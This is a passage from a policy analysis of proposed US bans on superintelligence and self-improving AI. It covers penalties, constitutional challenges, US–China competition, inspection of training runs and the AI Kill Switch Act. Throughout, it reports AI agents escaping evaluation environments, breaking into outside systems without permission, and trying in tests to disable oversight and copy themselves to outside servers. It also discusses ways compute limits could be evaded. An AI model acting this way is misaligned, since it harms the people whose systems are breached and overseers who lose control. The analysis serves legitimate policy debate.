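Khanna would spare small companies more directly, by having his agency concentrate on four large developers. The insurance rule might still matter to a fifth company trying to join them, because an insurer would probably charge more to cover a firm with no record. Sanders and Casar could reduce the problem by basing charter fees on revenue and publishing standard tests that the department runs itself, so that small applicants would not have to design and pay for their own. They could not remove it entirely, because a start-up,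 unlike a company the size of Google, may run out of money while waiting nine months for an answer.

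## Penalties and enforcement

Refusing a charter affects only companies that apply for one, so the Sanders–Casar bill relies on criminal law to deter everyone else. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Both would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans, so a company could be guilty before it had finished a banned system. The word "circumvent" could be interpreted broadly. Two companies that each trained half of a model to stay below the compute threshold would probably be circumventing the pause, but a company that found a way to train an equally good model with fewer operations might only be doing what the threshold allows.

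The introduced bill keeps the 20-year maximum sentence, but Cappelletti reported that it would apply "in some cases", which suggests shorter sentences for lesser violations. The bill would reportedly also bar offenders from working in the industry for ten years, long enough to end most careers in a field that changes this fast.

Khanna would punish a few specific acts, most of them by employees. Stan gives no sentences for them.

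| Bill | Who | For what | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Individuals | Violating or circumventing the bans or the pause | Intentional or reckless | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Sanders–Casar | Companies | The same | Not specified in the summary | Forced dissolution |
| Khanna | Employees | Disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment | Not specified | Criminal, length not given |
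| Khanna | Employees | Deploying an unauthorised system | Knowing | Criminal, length not given |
| Khanna | Whoever deploys the model | Deploying an AI model that destroys civilian populations | Not specified | Prosecution for a crime against humanity |

An advantage of Khanna's first proposed offence is that engineers know when they are switching off a log. But they also do this for good reasons, such as repairing the logging system, and safety researchers remove a model's safeguards to see what it could do without them. The bill would need an exception for authorised work. The offence would also not have covered the July break-in if, as seems likely, no employee disabled anything and the agents escaped on their own. Khanna's main aim is to ban self-improving models, but Stan lists no crime of building one, only of deploying a system without authorisation.

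The charge of crime against humanity would be mostly symbolic. In international law, it covers acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, with knowledge of the attack. A developer who carelessly releases a model that kills a million people has not knowingly taken part in an attack. Khanna could write a broader definition, but someone willing to risk destroying a population is unlikely to be deterred by the name of the charge. The compulsory liability insurance would probably affect companies' behaviour more, since they would have to pay for it before anything went wrong.

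### Dissolving a company

MeriTalk describes the corporate death penalty as a legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Soon after the announcement, Stoll noted in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office had not explained how this would work or whether the company's assets would be liquidated.

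American companies normally get their charters from a state, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. The nearest federal precedent is in banking, where regulators have been able since 1992 to cancel a national bank's charter after a conviction for money laundering. If the Sanders–Casar penalty meant only losing the new federal charter for advanced AI, it would work in much the same way, and a company could continue its other businesses. If it meant full dissolution, a court in a case against Google DeepMind would have to decide whether to dissolve only the AI laboratory or also the company that owns it, which runs Google's search engine and email.

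A successful appeal also can't bring a dissolved company back. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice, and when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, almost nothing was left of the firm. Dissolution could also make an AI system less safe for a while, because the people who know how to contain it would lose their jobs. The government would have to take control of the model before closing the company, and keep the model out of any sale of assets.

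### Who counts as reckless

In *Reason*, Schlangen also objects to punishing reckless violations. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. If she never noticed the risk, she is at most negligent, which would not be enough.

This gives managers at a frontier developer less protection than it seems to, because such companies regularly write about their risks. After what Anthropic told prospective investors about its accelerating research, for example, its managers could hardly claim they had never considered whether their next model might greatly accelerate it. They would have to argue that the risk was justified, so the jury would in effect decide whether frontier AI research is worth its dangers.

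A law that punished only intentional violations would catch almost nobody, because developers usually aim to build a more useful model and accept that it might deceive people. Such a law would also reward executives who avoided testing for banned traits. Under a recklessness standard, an executive's refusal to test a model they suspect has a banned trait is itself evidence against them.

The length of the prison sentence is harder to defend. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight years, and that crime requires a death. Under food and drug law, prosecutors can convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation, even if she didn't know about it, but a first offence carries at most a year. If the Sanders–Casar bill allows 20 years for a reckless violation that hurt nobody, its penalty is much harsher than either. The sponsors could reply that neither law deals with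 a danger to everyone alive. They could also keep the 20-year maximum for people who knowingly build a banned system and set a much lower one for reckless violations, without giving up much.

### An engineer finds a banned trait

Suppose an engineer leads the training of a new model at a company with a charter and an approved plan. After training ends, the company's testers find that the model can get around restrictions and break into well-defended computers, which is one of the banned traits.

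Whether a developer committed a crime by training a banned model depends on what she knew beforehand. If smaller trial versions had failed every hacking test, she was probably not reckless. If a version a tenth of the size had broken into three of twenty test systems, a prosecutor could argue that she must have expected the full model to do better, since larger models usually do.

Her position changes on Monday, even if she did nothing wrong before, because the bill also bans possession and the company now knows what it has. If it keeps the model, it is knowingly breaking the law. If it deletes the model, it may be destroying evidence, and it bypasses the department that is supposed to supervise the destruction. It could train the model further to remove the trait, but that is arguably developing a banned system. Reporting the model to the department is clearly right, but it means admitting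 to the offence. The department would probably not prosecute a company that called on Monday afternoon, but she would have to rely on its judgment.

Federal rules on dangerous germs handle the same problem better. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a patient's sample doesn't need to have registered to hold anthrax. It must report the finding, keep the sample secure and, unless officials tell it otherwise, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. Sanders and Casar could similarly protect a developer that disconnected the model, stopped using it and told the department within, say, three days. The protection should cover only possession, because if it also covered training, a company could knowingly build a banned model and avoid the penalty by reporting it afterwards.

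Outside testers would need protection too, because a tester that runs a model with a banned trait might count as possessing it, just as the developer would. Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from other organisations' evaluation environments and accessed real systems without permission, according to MeriTalk. A small nonprofit would probably stop testing rather than risk prison for its staff.

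Under Khanna's bill, the engineer would not commit any of the listed crimes by finding the trait, but she would if she then knowingly deployed the model without authorisation, or switched off its containment.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar call the proposed 20-year maximum sentence "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The most obvious comparison is the Atomic Energy Act, under which anyone who knowingly takes part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. The proposed maximum would be five years below that minimum. Another federal law does set a maximum of 20 years, for people who help the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist organisation or a state that sponsors terrorism.

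The AI bill has a stricter state-of-mind standard than the Atomic Energy Act, which requires a violator to have acted knowingly. Nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident while trying to improve a power station, but the engineer with the hacking model made a similar mistake with AI.

The comparison with nuclear inspections works best for training, because a large training run needs scarce equipment that is hard to hide. To reach the pause's threshold of 10^25 operations in a month, a developer would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling, the chips would draw around 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. Inspectors can find a data center that size, much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant.

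The comparison with nuclear inspections fails once a model has been trained. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in containers, and if someone steals any, the next inventory will show the loss. A trained model is a file of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Someone could copy the file in about eleven minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and the original would still be there when inspectors checked. In compressed form, the copy would run on a single server with eight AI chips.

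Supervised destruction of a banned system would not guarantee that the system was gone. Officials can watch a company erase every copy it admits to having, but they can't prove that no employee or thief has another. The staff would also still know how they built it. If the company were on trial, the court would need to keep a copy as evidence, because the defence could reasonably ask to test whether the system had the banned trait.

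### How the government would find violations

The sponsors want the new agency to monitor models throughout their life cycle, but their summary does not say what access the agency would have to companies' computers or to the data centres where they train models. It would probably need both, because electricity use can show that chips are running but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

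Inspectors could compare the plans that companies file before development with data centre records. Suppose a plan describes a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s, which takes about 58 days at normal efficiency. If the records showed those chips training models for 90 days, the company would have to explain the extra month. There might be a good reason, such as a run that crashed and had to start again, so inspectors would also need the logs of each job and someone able to read them.

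A ban on traits is harder to police, because a small model might have a banned trait without needing a plan. To find such models, the department would depend on tests, employees who report their own company, and accidents. So far the public has mostly learned about the accidents from the companies themselves. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other services, and that Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in the setup of a test. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, each of these statements could be used in a prosecution, so a company's lawyers would surely advise it to disclose less.

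Since 1978, the Justice Department has offered immunity to the first company to report a price-fixing cartel. An AI law could similarly promise a shorter sentence or protection from dissolution to a developer that reported an incident quickly, and reserve the harshest penalties for concealment. Khanna's proposal to make disabling logs a crime would help, since the auditors he wants inside each laboratory would need those logs to reconstruct what a model had done.

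### Constitutional challenges

A company facing dissolution would almost certainly challenge the law in court, and its best argument would probably be that the law is too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Sanders–Casar phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would require a similar guess about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

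The government could answer that the Court accepted laws that apply a loose standard to what a defendant actually did. Whether a particular model can break into a particular computer is a question of fact on which a jury can hear evidence. If a court reads the six traits as a complete list and largely ignores "could lead to", that part of the ban has a fair chance of surviving. "Greatly accelerate" is more vulnerable to challenge, because nobody can say where "greatly" begins. Courts also tolerate imprecise wording more when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. The recklessness standard therefore helps the government a little, and a requirement of knowledge would help it more.

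Free speech is probably a weaker ground for challenging the bans on building and running a system. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech since about 2000, but they let Congress regulate what the code does. In 2001, one of them upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The law is less clear on publishing a model's weights, and a scientific paper about how to automate research would have much stronger protection. The Atomic Energy Act does restrict ideas, treating information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Sanders and Casar's summary proposes no similar rule for AI.

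Inspectors may need a warrant if an AI developer refuses to let them in, but Congress could mostly avoid this problem by drafting the bill carefully. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, though they can get one without evidence of a specific violation. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, and in 2015 it listed only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard. It might one day add chartered AI developers. Until then, the bill could let the department apply for a warrant within hours and limit the search to the developer's own records, since a data centre may also hold the files of thousands of unrelated customers.

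The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish people for something that was legal when they did it. Companies could not be punished for having trained today's models, but Congress can make it a crime to keep them. When the government banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court later threw out the ban for a reason unrelated to retroactive punishment. Without a similar grace period in the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer whose current model has a banned trait could be breaking the law as soon as the bill took effect.

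## Whether one country can ban it

American prosecutors could enforce these penalties only against people and companies within their reach. Castro, the ITIF president who wanted safety work to continue alongside development, argued in the think tank's statement that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He wrote that a ban would therefore give Beijing a decisive lead in the most important technology of the coming decades while doing nothing to eliminate the risks.

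Trump made the argument more bluntly at the United Nations on September 22. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, and he claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead (Roll Call printed the remarks). He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was probably objecting to any slowdown, not just to a ban on what Sanders and Casar call superintelligence.

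Casar told reporters the next day that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He named nobody, but the heads of two leading laboratories had said something similar. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Sanders used both remarks to promote his data centre bill in his office's March announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

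The strength of the objection depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If a government could, the first to have one might gain overwhelming military and economic power, and an American ban would help rival countries. If nobody could, being first would not bring that power. Khanna takes this view, and wrote to Chinese AI companies that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control". In that case, a ban would give rivals no advantage, but a superintelligence built abroad could still be dangerous.

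Even then, Castro's "nothing" is too strong. If the US and China each build a superintelligence, and each project has an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. An American ban would cut that to 10%. The ban would help less if both projects were likely to fail for the same reason. It would increase the overall risk if it raised the Chinese project's risk above 19%, for instance because the work passed to less careful developers. But Chinese developers might take more care if they had no American rival close behind them.

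### What the bills would do abroad

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders and Casar list international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls as the means. The new AI department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes the aim as getting foreign governments to enact similar policies. That would be easier than negotiating a treaty with inspections, but each government would judge its own compliance.

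Stan reported that Khanna's bill would ask the administration for enforceable agreements and for narrow export controls meant to keep China and other rivals from building dangerous AI. Both bills leave the hardest part, negotiation, to the president. Congress can declare a policy but can't make him negotiate, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. At the UN, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

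Congress has more power over exports. Export controls would also matter more during a domestic pause, because American companies would have idle chips that foreign developers would want to rent. Sanders's data centre bill would have barred exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws to guard against the dangers of AI, giving those countries a reason to pass some. The September 3 summary of the superintelligence bill has no such condition.

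Export controls on chips don't stop researchers from moving. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a developer might try to continue the banned work from London or Abu Dhabi. Sanders and Casar could prevent some of these moves by applying the ban to American citizens and companies wherever they work.

The domestic pause would start regardless of what other countries did. Congress could meet Hassabis's condition by delaying the pause until China accepted an equivalent one, but that would let Beijing decide whether an American safety law took effect. Congress could instead start the pause at once and let it lapse after six months if serious talks had not begun. This would give American diplomats something to offer, though a Chinese government that wanted to overtake the US could keep talking for as long as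 the pause lasted.

Khanna asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards caught up. None replied by his deadline of September 22. He then wrote again to ask whether they were developing self-improving systems, had ways to disable a model that escaped control, and would permit independent inspections, according to Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

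Little can be inferred from their silence, because a Chinese company could hardly promise inspections to an American congressman without its government's permission, and Khanna's second letters also accused the companies of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses. Khanna said each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the two governments. Barbu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor* that he wanted such a treaty to ban AI self-improvement and allow inspections of the laboratories.

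### How far ahead the United States is

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap may have narrowed since. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models dated November 20, wrote of "near-frontier performance". These assessments cover released models, so the American lead is longer if American developers are keeping stronger models to themselves.

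The gap between the US and China in computing capacity is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated on November 6 that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A job that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about fourteen months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

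A Chinese developer can spread its work over several sites, which need not be in different countries, but Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The United States tightened its chip export rules just before Trump and Xi met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to that computing power.

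Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising given such a large deficit in computing. Epoch AI once estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, making up a fourteenfold difference through better methods alone would take about two and a half years. Part of the explanation may be that American developers rarely devote their largest site to training one model. The House Homeland Security Committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training on those models' answers.

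If the committee is right, a pause in the United States would also slow Chinese developers. They could reach roughly the level of the last American model by copying, but would have to make further advances themselves. The committee did not draw this conclusion, and its recommendations include building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models. But Castro's prediction that China would take a decisive lead is weaker if Chinese developers depend this much on the American companies he wants to keep running.

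### What a lead of some months would allow

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops all frontier development, while China carries on. The table shows who would be ahead after pauses of different lengths, depending on how much Chinese progress slowed without new American models to learn from. The lead is in months of progress at China's present speed.

| Chinese progress | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
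|---|---|---|---|
| At the present speed | US ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 17 months | China ahead by 29 months |
| At half the speed | US ahead by 4 months | China ahead by 5 months | China ahead by 11 months |
| At a quarter of the speed | US ahead by 5.5 months | US ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 2 months |

A seven-month lead is therefore enough for a pause of a few months, which might give developers time to fix a known safety problem or test a worrying model properly, or give diplomats time to start talks. It probably isn't enough to set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could easily take two or three years. American developers might recover some lost ground after a pause because they would still have more chips. They would have no such chance under a permanent ban on superintelligence, and any lead would eventually run out if other countries never accepted a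 ban.

The lead might last longer than these figures suggest. If other American developers have doubled their pace, as METR estimated Anthropic had, a rival working at the old pace would need fourteen months to match their last seven months of progress. But Chinese developers can use AI in their research too, and the lead could disappear immediately if someone stole an American developer's best model.

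### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At the White House on September 24, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two sides agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and reached an understanding about a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had agreed to create the channel, but Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reported that they had only agreed to discuss one. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and cited the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

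If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick message through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to know what had happened, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the July break-in.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump still rejected global regulation of AI that day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

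On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

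Neither government has reported discussing a ban on superintelligence or self-improving AI, although Sanders had urged Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence with Xi. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. Given how Trump uses the word, they may only have been talking about AI. Xi's phrase "under human control" could mean a ban on systems that nobody can control, or merely a rule that a person must trigger a system's actions.

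### What inspectors could check

A serious agreement would need inspections, because neither government would trust the other to comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted, drafted a detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they were used to check compliance with the training limit.

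Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could watch the factories, number each chip and visit the sites that declared them, but they would have to count very accurately. If a country owned the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100s and hid 1% of them, those 5,000 chips could do about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, six times the Sanders–Casar threshold and sixty times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

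Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but some violations would not need one. A training run of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month and draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as many factories and office complexes use. Enforcing a strict limit therefore depends more on counting chips than on finding large data centres.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, suggested that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer would hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a small part of it to see whether the result matched the snapshots. A developer that hid a training run would have snapshots it couldn't explain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe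 six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They note that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against cheating.

Newer training methods make it harder to tell training apart from customer use. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. For much of that time, the chips are producing answers, just as they do for customers, so a monitor that measured only electricity or network traffic could easily confuse the two.

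Research on algorithms would be the hardest to detect. A few people with a modest number of chips can test a new training method on small models, and the result may be an idea short enough to send in an email. Each such idea reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so secret research could gradually make a fixed compute limit ineffective, even if inspectors counted every chip correctly.

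Scher and colleagues would make dangerous research illegal and check compliance in several ways, since no single method would be enough. Interviews, informants and intelligence agencies can find a large secret programme, but not reliably. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989. The convention had no inspections, so an AI agreement could do better, but the Soviet example is a reason not to rely on laws and informants alone.

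A ban on self-improvement would be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, the other thing Congress might want other countries to prohibit. A model that designs its successor spends most of its time writing code and reading results, and ordinary customers use models for the same tasks. Inspectors could slow the work by limiting the number of chips available for experiments. But to establish that no model was doing AI research, they would have to read what the models were working on, including the commercial and military projects that each government would most want to hide from the other.

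## Who supports and opposes the bans, and whether Congress could pass one

Only the president can negotiate a ban with China, but Congress could pass a domestic one without waiting for him. Few members have publicly called for one. The press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office announcing the bill names only Casar and Sanders. On October 26, the open letter *No More Blank Checks for AI* on Resistbot was still asking members of both chambers to cosponsor the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3.

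Casar has had more success with letters. In August he led 31 members in demanding information from OpenAI about its July break-in, and 23 in a similar letter to Anthropic. The letters roughly indicate how many of his colleagues will follow him on AI, though asking a company for information carries much less political risk than supporting 20-year prison sentences.

Yassamin Ansari, who called for both a pause and a ban the day after the election, also wants "regulation of this out of control industry" (Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York joined Sanders in March on the bill to stop the building of data centres, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". She has therefore backed a kind of pause, but the bill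 would not outlaw any AI system, and companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

Khanna has kept some distance from the Sanders–Casar bill. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced it, Roll Call quoted him asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". His own plan, which became public five days later, would ban self-improvement until an agency approves it. A Democrat who dislikes permanent bans could still support that.

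### What Democratic leaders want instead

Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become Senate majority leader, said two days after the election that his priorities would include protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Reuters. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a leading House Democrat on AI, plans bills on independent testing and companies' liability. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

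None of these plans conflicts with a ban, but committee chairs have limited time for hearings, and most would rather spend it on their own bills. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If she becomes chair in January, Sanders may have to persuade her to take up his plan as well as hers.

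Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for an independent agency with power to police AI developers, may become an ally of Sanders and Casar. Such an agency is a large part of Sanders and Casar's bill, although he could vote for the agency and still oppose the ban.

Before the election, Semafor described "tremendous appetite" among House Democrats for regulating AI. Casar told the outlet that local opposition to data centres was the "tremors of a bigger political earthquake coming", and that job losses would bring more opposition from both parties. He may well be right, but a ban on superintelligence would do little for voters angry about electricity bills or lost jobs, because today's models can replace workers and already use the electricity. These voters may prefer Schumer's priorities to Casar's.

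### The 2025 statement and the people behind the bill

Support for a ban looks much broader outside Congress, mostly because of a statement the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too, as did five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) also named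 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lead to modern AI.

These people signed the statement eleven months before the Sanders–Casar bill existed, and many of them could oppose the bill without contradicting themselves. The statement would let governments lift the prohibition once its two conditions were met, while the bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent. The statement also doesn't include prison sentences, a new department or a list of precursor characteristics. The Future of Life Institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform *all* humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition would exclude a model that beats a typical adult but not the best specialists, whereas the reported wording of the bill doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with.

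Khanna's plan is closer to the statement in that his ban could end. But it would end when an agency approved the activity, and he has not said the agency would need scientific consensus or public support.

People often cite Bannon as evidence that the right might support a ban. Cappelletti reported that he and Sanders attended the same AI conference in September. Their attendance shows that they share a worry about AI and are willing to do so publicly, but not that Bannon supports a bill that would create a new federal department.

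The named supporters of the bill itself are less famous. Cappelletti quotes two of the staff and experts who signed on, both employees of frontier developers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. Their support still helps the sponsors, because people who work on these systems are harder to dismiss as ignorant of them, and because the bill could put their own jobs at risk.

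Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is also collecting signatures for the bill through a petition titled *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the Daily Kos campaign page. The petition cites scientists who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%. An environmental group can attract people who first became interested in AI because of a data centre near their home, but it is less likely to attract Republicans.

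### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bans' closest rival is a bill that would let developers build more capable systems but require them to be able to stop those systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the largest developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to report incidents and preserve the records so investigators could work out what went wrong.

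The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would be graduated. For instance, if a company's agents started probing a hospital chain's computers, the secretary might first order the company to run fewer agents, and order a full shutdown only if that failed.

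Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", which neither Sanders nor Casar would say publicly. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the act, went further and argued that it would help the industry: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He thinks customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can reliably stop them.

All three proposed bans would make it illegal for a developer to let a model design its successor and start the next training run without asking anyone, at least after the process had repeated. The Kill Switch Act would allow this as long as the developer could stop it. The secretary could intervene if the system was capable of catastrophic harm, but would first have to know about the project, and the act apparently doesn't require companies to ask permission before they start.

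A kill switch also works only if someone uses it in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, and a switch would not have helped until then. A developer also cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded or stolen. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the act, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. This is a good reason to require a switch but also a reason not to rely on one, since the developer cannot control a copy on someone else's server.

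People who want a ban can support the act as a first step. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said the risk of extinction needed more work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants firms to disclose how they use AI in research, also supports the act.

The Alliance for Secure AI has taken the clearest middle position on the Sanders–Casar bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said in a statement printed by Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end their competition in AI. He also wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act swiftly, so by "measured" he seems to mean less sweeping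 rather than slower.

Members of Congress have also introduced milder bipartisan bills. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore these guidelines. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would collect information about automated research without limiting it.

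### The administration and its accord

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. After the election he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic cost of slowing down.

The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Companies signed it with Trump on September 29, a day after Khanna's summary became public. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

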